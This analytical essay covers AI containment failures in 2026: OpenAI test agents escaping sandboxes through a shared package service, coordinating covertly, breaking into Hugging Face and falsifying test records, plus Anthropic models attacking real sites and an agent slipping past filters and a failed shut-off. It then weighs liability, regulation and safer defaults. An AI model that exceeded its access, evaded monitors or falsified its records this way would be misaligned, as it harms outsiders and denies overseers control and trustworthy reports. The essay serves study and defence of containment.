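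Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the argument gives little support to someone who wants to release a system secretly. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Containment would be especially useful during that pause, when researchers could study the finished system and make it safer.

No dying person is known to have freed an advanced AI. The hope of curing disease does motivate some AI developers, but their companies also expect to earn money from AI, so it is hard to tell how much more slowly they would move if the medical benefits were smaller.

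### Provocateurs

Some people give an AI dangerous freedom mainly to amuse themselves or attract attention. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT as "ChaosGPT", gave it goals that included destroying humanity, and let it run without approving each step. It looked up nuclear weapons, failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter. It did no known damage, because it was too weak to do much and had little access beyond web search and a social media account.

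The user may have meant it as a joke, a warning or both. Even a motive this rare matters when millions of people have the same tool. If one user in a million would try something similar, a product with ten million users would have about ten of them.

Auto-GPT relied on a model on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have cut off the user's access. It could not have done this if the user had been running an open-weight model at home. Publishing weights makes provocateurs harder to stop, even though the people who do it usually have very different aims.

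### How much does activism matter?

There is no publicly documented case of anyone freeing a frontier model for the model's own sake. Whoever leaked LLaMA apparently did not act out of concern for it, and Lemoine did not release the model he was concerned about.

A secret release might have gone unnoticed, but an activist would often want publicity. Few people can copy a leading model and also strongly believe it deserves freedom. Anyone who released one would risk prison and lose their influence inside the company, and an AI's supporters can usually do more for it by campaigning.

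Activism of this kind has therefore had far less effect than profit or error. Millions of people started using Muse for everyday help, and a misconfiguration put Anthropic's test models online. Openness matters much more than the other convictions, because developers can never disconnect a model once its weights are published. But openness has spread furthest where it also helps companies sell chips, attract researchers or save money.

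Even a very rare motive can matter if many people can copy a powerful model. If 3,000 of a company's employees had access to the weights, and each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of releasing them on principle, the chance of a release would be about 3% a year. Restricting access to 100 people would reduce that chance to 0.1%. The company could do this without finding out what its employees believe. Restricting access would also protect the weights against theft and bribery.

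## How do ordinary security mistakes connect systems that were meant to be isolated?

In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly reached real computers that their developers had not meant them to reach. Most of the known cases happened during tests or training. They depended on ordinary human decisions, such as sharing a login, trusting a contractor's settings or letting a test continue after an alarm. Nobody had released the systems on principle, and no customer had asked for the connection.

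An earlier, smaller incident happened in 2024, when OpenAI was testing its o1 model on hacking exercises and one exercise failed to start properly. According to ZME Science, a misconfiguration gave the model control over other programs on the test machine, and the model used that control to get the answer. The mistake is not known to have harmed any outside organisation.

### The package service behind the Hugging Face break-in

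OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. This left the sandbox as the main protection.

The models needed to install software as they worked. Downloading it directly would have required an outside connection for every sandbox, so OpenAI ran an internal service that stored software packages and fetched new ones when necessary. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did this to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable.

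The service was a reasonable precaution, but it linked the sandboxes to the same machine, which had internet access. Many of the sandboxes also shared a login by design. Agents that should have worked separately left notes for one another on the service and eventually used previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. The people on call said there was no need to stop the test. Hacking tests produce suspicious traffic even when they go as planned, which may have made the alarm seem less serious.

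On 5 July, after the package service crashed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about, removed the shared login from new work and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling the incident did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

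OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had expanded its monitoring before making this estimate, so it doesn't show how well the older version would have worked.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff began the investigation that traced the attack to their own agents only after an alert on 19 July.

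The agents also used some of the working login details that users of Hugging Face and other services had mistakenly exposed on the public internet. A developer that accidentally puts a capable system online therefore also creates a risk for strangers who have been careless with their own security.

### A contractor's open connection

The testing company Irregular ran its exercises in an environment that was already online, so the models didn't need to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. In these exercises, a model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection at the time, and Anthropic told the models in its prompts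 that they had no internet access.

In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target company a name that matched a real website. When Anthropic's model Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real site that shared its name with a fictional target. Both developers had relied on the same contractor, so a fault in its environment affected both.

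Looking up the invented name before the test would probably have prevented the confusion. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could also have checked every route to the internet in advance and watched the logs during the tests. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The company now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, while a statement that there is no internet access would be false.

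Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. But it later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For the tests that went wrong, it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic realized that the search had missed some runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

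### Live access without clear limits

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test systems to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its testers told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model registered accounts with outside companies, for example, although the exercise did not require it.

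The institute was monitoring the connection and noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began. It contained the activity within about an hour.

Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October covers milder incidents, in which its models also had live access by design. Search Engine Journal reports that the public tests that developers use to compare models' web-search abilities run on the live internet by default. A developer can therefore connect a model to the internet by running a standard test.

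In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In another case, a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

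The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The Tribune reports that Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than its earlier incidents, but they show that a practice task may differ little from a real one when both use the same connection. A developer who allows a live connection has to anticipate every action it wants to forbid, whereas a forgotten rule usually affects nobody when the task runs on a stored copy of a website.

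### A gap in OpenAI's new defences

By 20 September, OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, but another agent got online during a training task. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's filters blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent reached the chatbot through a gap elsewhere in the filters.

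OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the training run was safe. It "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

The monitoring detected this attempt about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shut-off failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Some alerts had classed an agent as contained because it had failed to get the information it was looking for. This was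 a mistake, because an agent can reach an outside service and still receive a useless answer.

Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first such access OpenAI had reported since it announced its security improvements in August, and concludes that the improvements were insufficient. This is clearly true of the filters and the shut-off, although OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm within minutes this time.

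### How long the mistakes lasted

| Tests or training | Intended access | Actual access | Main error | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July | Software packages through an internal service | Live internet and Hugging Face's systems | A shared service with an outside link, no monitoring of reasoning, missed warnings | 8 days after the break-in began |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models, from January | None | Live internet and real organisations' systems | A misconfiguration that neither company checked for | About 3 months for the April incident, 7 for January's |
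| UK AI Security Institute, July | Live internet, mainly for tools | Unauthorised use of outside services | No clear rules for using the internet | Within 3 days |
| Anthropic's web tasks, disclosed in October | Live websites | Real forms, a flawed university server and paid data | Incomplete rules and faulty tasks | 72 days for the false police tip |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | A stored copy of the web | A public chatbot | An incomplete filter and a failed shut-off | About 15 minutes |

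How quickly companies detected a problem depended heavily on whether anyone was watching while the system ran. Those that searched their records later often took months. For example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August and informed the government on 10 September.

Checking a sample of records afterwards is also a poor way to find rare failures. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation records.

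Developers can't rely on the affected organisations to tell them, either. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the activity. The public record is therefore probably incomplete. It comes mostly from developers and testers that looked for incidents and published what they found, so a company with no known incidents may have searched less.

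### Why companies neglect security

Security takes time now, and its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Suppose a company could spend $150,000 a year to check that every test is isolated, and the checks would prevent an accident with a 2% chance each year of costing the company $10 million. The company would avoid an average of $200,000 a year in losses, so the checks would be worthwhile even if it ignored any harm to outsiders.

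The company may still skip the checks, because even without them there is a 90% chance of no accident in five years. After five years without an accident, a manager who cancelled them would have saved $750,000 and would appear to have made a good decision.

Tighter security also slows work in ways managers can see. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher who waits two days for permission to install a program notices the delay, but can't tell whether it prevented another break-in.

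Staff can set up a shared service once and use it for many projects, and a shared login spares them from creating and replacing thousands of separate ones. But a single flaw or stolen login can then affect every project. In OpenAI's case, the package service also let supposedly separate agents exchange information.

Exceptions accumulate for similar reasons. In OpenAI's research environment, some tasks were supposed to run without a connection, while others needed software packages or limited browsing. Each exception can be sensible, but the engineer who adds one may not know about the others. OpenAI's technical report notes that gaps often result from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. Anthropic also traced some faults in its training systems to old, untidy code. In the spring of 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them.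 It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including misconfigurations and broken tasks.

Even careful engineers will probably leave a gap somewhere in a large system. If each of 30 services has an independent 2% chance of a flaw that would let an agent out, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

Halving the chance of a flaw in each service would reduce the chance that at least one has a flaw to 26%. Removing 20 of the services would reduce it to 18%, so a company may gain more by connecting fewer services than by making each one more secure. If the company adds a second barrier with an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both the barrier and at least one of the original 30 services are flawed is about 4.5%. OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking after the September incident. Such layers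 protect much less if the same person configures both from the same incorrect list.

A flaw causes harm only if someone or something finds it, and AI tests involve a very large number of attempts. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, it has about a 1% chance of finding it in 100 runs but will almost certainly find it in 100,000. A mistake that employees might have overlooked for years can therefore cause harm within days.

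Impossible tasks make this more likely, because agents that can't finish a task as intended tend to try other ways. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October also began with unclear or impossible tasks. The company now asks outside testers to confirm before starting that every task has a solution.

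### Older evidence from USB drives and industrial controls

People were connecting supposedly isolated systems long before they had AI agents. An air gap works only if nobody carries anything harmful across it. In a study published in 2016, Matthew Tischer and colleagues left 297 USB drives around a University of Illinois campus. The drives held harmless files that contacted the researchers when someone opened them. People opened files on at least 45% of the drives, the first within six minutes. Most of those who answered a survey said they had wanted to find the owner.

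Staff at a secure site would presumably be more careful than people on a campus, but a few exceptions are enough to defeat an air gap. If 100 employees each find a drive and each has an independent 1% chance of plugging it in, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The study also shows that people can make security mistakes without being lazy or greedy, such as when they are trying to return lost property.

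Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power plants, are a closer comparison. In 2011, Éireann Leverett, then a student at Cambridge, used two years of data from a search engine for connected devices and found more than 10,000 of these systems online, although operators often maintained that their systems were separate from the internet. Only 17% of the systems he found required authorisation to connect. The same year, Sean McGurk, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that his teams had assessed hundreds of private companies and had never found an operations network completely separate from the company's other networks. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two.

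Connections to systems that were meant to be isolated usually have a practical purpose. Remote access lets an engineer check a pumping station from home instead of driving there at night, and it lets a supplier repair a machine without sending anyone. Operators may leave a connection in place after they no longer need it, because removing it takes work and could break something. AI companies are making connections and forgetting about them in much the same way, but the systems they connect can look for ways to get out of their isolation.

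### Negligence or unexpected ability?

In its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that security must keep up with rapidly improving models. On this reading, the company's precautions had been reasonable, but its models had become better at hacking than it expected. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws unknown even to the software's maker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the break-in the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and successfully carrying out such an attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered.

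Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued that the break-in was mainly a failure of containment, and that the outcome still depends on the security principles of the past three decades. His employer sells security products, but OpenAI partly agrees with him. According to its technical report, it remains vital to give each system only the access it needs, separate systems and check identities. The shared login and shared package service went against the first two principles.

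Security researcher Marcus Hutchins criticised OpenAI for presenting its disclosure as publicity first and an apology second. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, he also noted that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Negligence is a different charge because it means failing to take reasonable care, which doesn't require intent.

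In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For example, skipping a $10,000 precaution that would prevent a 1% chance of a $5 million loss is negligent, because the expected loss is $50,000. Hand's formula resembles the earlier calculation of whether a developer should connect a system, except that he counted other people's losses in full.

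By that standard, the case for negligence is strongest in the tests at Irregular. Checking whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet takes little effort, and the models being tested had been told to attack. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after finding that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. This finding makes the models' behaviour more worrying but doesn't excuse the open connection. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

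The Hugging Face case is more mixed. OpenAI could hardly have fixed flaws that nobody knew about, but it could have monitored the tests and responded differently to the warnings. By 6 July it had evidence that an intruder had controlled its package service, and it restarted the tests a day later. Surprise is also a less convincing excuse because ExploitGym was meant to test how well the models could hack. A company that doesn't yet know how well a model can hack should build a sandbox that can contain a very capable one.

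These choices look easier in hindsight than they were. The people on call in June saw one alarm among many and did not know it would lead to a break-in at another company. But their uncertainty could also have been a reason to pause the test, since a day's delay usually does far less harm than a serious intrusion.

The two readings are also compatible. As models get better at finding flaws, the probability of an accident rises, and under Hand's formula more precautions become reasonable. The misconfiguration that did little harm with o1 in 2024 could be much more dangerous with a model from 2026. Unexpected ability is therefore a better defence for the first serious incident than for later ones. By September, OpenAI knew its agents could exploit gaps in its network, but it still had not tested its filters and automatic shut-off well enough to find the faults before an agent did.

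## Can the incentives be changed?

In October 2026, two leading AI companies disconnected part of their own work from the internet. Anthropic cut live access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, and on 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models on a stored copy of the web. As far as is publicly known, no law or court required either company to do this. These decisions are the strongest evidence so far that developers will give up connections they once found useful, although both companies kept the connections that customers pay for.

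### What the companies disconnected

According to The Tribune, Anthropic's restriction will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic moved some public tests offline and dropped others. It also changed its models' web access tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The new tools blocked every case the company had found, but this is a modest achievement because engineers can usually prevent a failure from recurring once they know how it happened.

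OpenAI's policy covers training and most evaluation. The company will restore live access when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not describe those safeguards. Under such a loose condition, a company could stay offline for years or reconnect next month without breaking a promise, depending on whether it is cautious or in a hurry.

OpenAI was already using the stored copy on 20 September, when a model found a way out of it, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The October announcement added a public commitment, which would make a return to live access more embarrassing.

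### What it cost

Both companies also stopped some of their work for a time while they improved their safeguards.

| Company | Period | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
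| Anthropic | November until at least January | Pretraining of its next flagship model |

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but some work took much longer to resume. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total. If the monitored activity took up half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring it would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI also had its own agents attack its defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), according to TechCentral.ie.

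Anthropic gave up staff time, among other things. Each team it moved to security work had to meet set criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Steven Adler warned of "huge overhead" in an interview quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026). That overhead would come from cutting the data centres off completely. OpenAI's arrangement avoids much of it because its researchers don't have to move. Adler's objection is also partly about competition, since he had in mind a company acting alone. If every developer had the same overhead, none would fall behind the others because of it.

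### What stayed connected

OpenAI kept some outside links to collect measurements, store logs and check identities. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, and that the company then corrected the software and tightened the restrictions. Removing the links altogether could make the models harder to watch, because staff use some of the links to see what the models are doing.

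According to OpenAI, its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. A route may still exist, and OpenAI acknowledges that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

A model also gains connections after training. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model internally, they can give it access to much more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The company then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools.

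Customers can still connect the finished product to their email, bank and other accounts. OpenAI does offer a more limited web search that uses only stored pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* recommends it for research on stable subjects and warns that some pages may not be stored. A user researching a bridge's history loses little by searching offline, but checking whether the bridge is open this morning requires the live web.

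### What moved the companies?

OpenAI's explanations of its August pause aren't quite consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But its announcement listed the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent, and the company had halted some research runs immediately after the break-in.

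In the other development, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. A rule written before the crisis therefore probably had some effect, even though OpenAI wrote it and could have changed it.

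The companies also feared for their own systems, which gave them a more selfish reason. In *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, Franzen (2026) reports that the agents in the July incident, which had also got into OpenAI's own cloud systems, falsified some records of what they had done during the tests. A developer bears nearly all of this kind of harm, because it can't confidently improve or sell a model that has corrupted its own test results.

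Publicity clearly affected what OpenAI disclosed. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after outsiders made it public. Publicity explains the September pause less fully. The agent had reached only a chatbot, with no known harm, and OpenAI's own monitoring had detected this. The company could probably have corrected the fault quietly, although after July a leak would have been very damaging.

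Government pressure was growing too. By 10 August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. EdexLive reports that the White House later told AI companies to secure their systems, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted without permission on government websites. That directive probably came too late to explain OpenAI's stored web, which was in use by 20 September.

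All of these pressures depended on harm to outsiders, and many people at the companies presumably cared about that harm for its own sake. The public evidence doesn't show exactly how much each motive mattered, but it suggests that the companies didn't need very different incentives to cut off live access in training. No customer was paying for that access, and even a selfish developer may prefer a good substitute. Persuading the companies to restrict products that earn billions would be much harder.

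Investors may also push companies away from caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, though another found the company's warnings credible.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability is the most direct way to reduce the externality, because it makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate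 safeguards. The suit came after the October cut-offs, so it cannot have caused them, but it may affect how long they last.

Liability deters a developer only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the developer and win compensation. In the earlier example, with a gain of $50 million and an expected harm of $200 million, the developer leaves the system unconnected only if it bears more than 25% of the harm. If victims notice half of all harms and win full compensation for 40% of those, the developer bears 20% and still connects the system. If compulsory incident reports let victims learn of 80% of harms, the developer would bear 32% and would not connect it. Victims do overlook such harms, as Anthropic found when it contacted the organisations its models had attacked.

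Courts could also make up for undetected harms by raising the awards. If only one harm in five leads to a payment, awarding five times the damage would make the developer pay, on average, for the full harm. But very large awards would discourage companies from looking for incidents. When Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own records, for example, it created evidence that others could use against it.

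Heavy liability can also block useful systems. If the system in the example also saved its users $200 million, connecting it would leave society $50 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $150 million, so it would refuse to connect the system unless it could charge users for more of those savings. A negligence rule reduces this problem, because a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution doesn't have to pay. However, it is hard to decide which precautions are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

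Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the law is already strong. He said a company whose AI caused damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities and called the current fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so it would lose business if they slowed down. Huang would also need to explain why those liabilities did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Perhaps the companies underestimated the danger, in which case higher penalties alone would not have helped much.

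### Binding every developer

Regulation can make caution worthwhile even for companies that don't trust one another. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gained 2 by connecting, whatever its rival did. A fine of more than 2 for connecting would make waiting the better choice for both, and neither would have to guess the other's plans.

Amodei has proposed this kind of solution twice. On 12 September he published an essay warning that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and proposed a three-part plan. Anthropic committed to the first part, which was to give outside safety evaluators permanent access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours.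 This step did not require Anthropic to slow its own training.

The second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants US federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before release. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Companies would also have to report serious incidents publicly. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

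Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 others would follow. Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. He argued that only a law could ensure that every company took such precautions.

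Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. A rule can protect established companies without mentioning their competitors. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $200 million.

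The danger is greater for some parts of the plan than for others. A licensing system for testers could become slow and expensive enough to keep newcomers out, while incident reports would cost little for a company with few incidents. Lawmakers could also exempt companies whose models are well below the frontier. Amodei may want to hold back competitors, but the rules could still be good.

Exemptions that are too generous create a different problem. Tom's Hardware reports that a safety bill proposed by Anthropic would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. That would spare small companies a lot of paperwork. But a break-in that did $10 million of damage might fall outside the law, even though it could be the best warning of a much larger one.

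Foreign developers are harder to regulate, so a delay at home could let them catch up. When open models, many of them Chinese, are three to six months behind the best closed ones, a six-week delay uses up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a delay of 60 to 90 days could use up between a third and all of it. This objection is weaker against containment rules, because a developer that trains on stored web pages can keep working at close to its usual speed and also makes its own systems more secure. A country could therefore require containment without giving up much of its lead, even if a long pause would give up too much.

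So far the US government has relied mainly on companies' promises. After a meeting at the White House, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. A public promise makes a company look worse if it breaks its word, but it doesn't change the profit from doing so.

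### Agreeing to wait

Companies that would all prefer to wait may need only enough confidence in one another to do so. The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but not for an immediate slowdown. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls "pacing" an anodyne term and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

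A signature is weak evidence of what a company will do, because a company that is unwilling to wait can easily sign too. In the earlier coordination game, a company should wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will wait too. Suppose it is 60% sure, and that 95% of companies willing to wait would sign such a letter, as would 80% of unwilling ones. Learning that the rival has signed raises the company's confidence to only 64%. Now suppose the rival instead pauses first, at real expense, as 40% of willing companies and 10% of unwilling ones would. The company's confidence rises to 86%, so it should wait.

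OpenAI's August pause was a costly signal of this kind. Anthropic did not immediately follow, saying that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, but by 1 September Axios was reporting that Anthropic had paused some of its training. By November the leaders of both companies were citing their own voluntary pauses when they called for stricter rules, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. This looks more like companies responding to one another than a race in which nobody dares slow down, but the evidence covers only two companies over a few months.

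On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a more formal arrangement in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants to help measure progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published its own record. A shared measure would make it easier to see whether a rival was keeping to the agreement.

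OpenAI has not specified where the threshold would be or what would count as passing the check. Companies can agree on the principle much more easily than on a threshold that would soon require one of them to stop. They would also need a way to detect cheating, since a developer could report results for one model while secretly training another. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to delay their products, so companies may need the government's approval to cooperate openly.

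### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Neither liability nor a treaty would restrain a developer that believes its system is safe. Outside evaluators can help because they have less reason to share the company's optimism. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will assess whether models might secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

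In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, not permanently. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and when missing evidence limits its conclusions.

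Evaluators can also miss the problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model that was more willing to escape sandboxes and attack other systems in simulations, but it still looked largely normal in broad safety tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. An outside evaluator who runs the same broad tests as the developer would probably miss the misalignment too, and their approval would make the company more confident without good reason.

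Incident reports correct overconfidence by letting companies learn from each other's failures. Suppose five developers have each run 10,000 tests, and one test in 20,000 leads to a serious incident. Each developer has a 61% chance of having seen no serious incident and may conclude that its methods are safe. If they combine their records, the chance that all 50,000 tests ran without a serious incident is 8%. OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and within weeks Meta reported that one of its models had also broken into an outside system during a test.

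A company that searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes what it finds may seem less safe to the public than one that never looked. A law requiring every developer to search and report would remove this disadvantage. Regulators would still need a way to check the searches, because Anthropic's first review missed an incident even though the company was trying to find them all.

### Safer defaults

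Many of the accidents of 2026 happened because someone overlooked a connection, and a company can reduce such errors without changing anyone's motives. Suppose staff set up 500 test environments and forget the network setting in 2% of them. If new environments are connected by default, ten models go online unnoticed. With disconnection as the default, ten tests may stop working instead, and the researchers who need them will complain within hours, so the oversight causes delays rather than break-ins.

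Anthropic now applies this idea to its contractors. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must use secure sandboxes without internet access. This requirement addresses the most immediate cause of the incidents in Irregular's tests.

When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this change, the people on call let the hacking test continue after an alarm. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a tired employee no longer has to prove that something is wrong before stopping the work.

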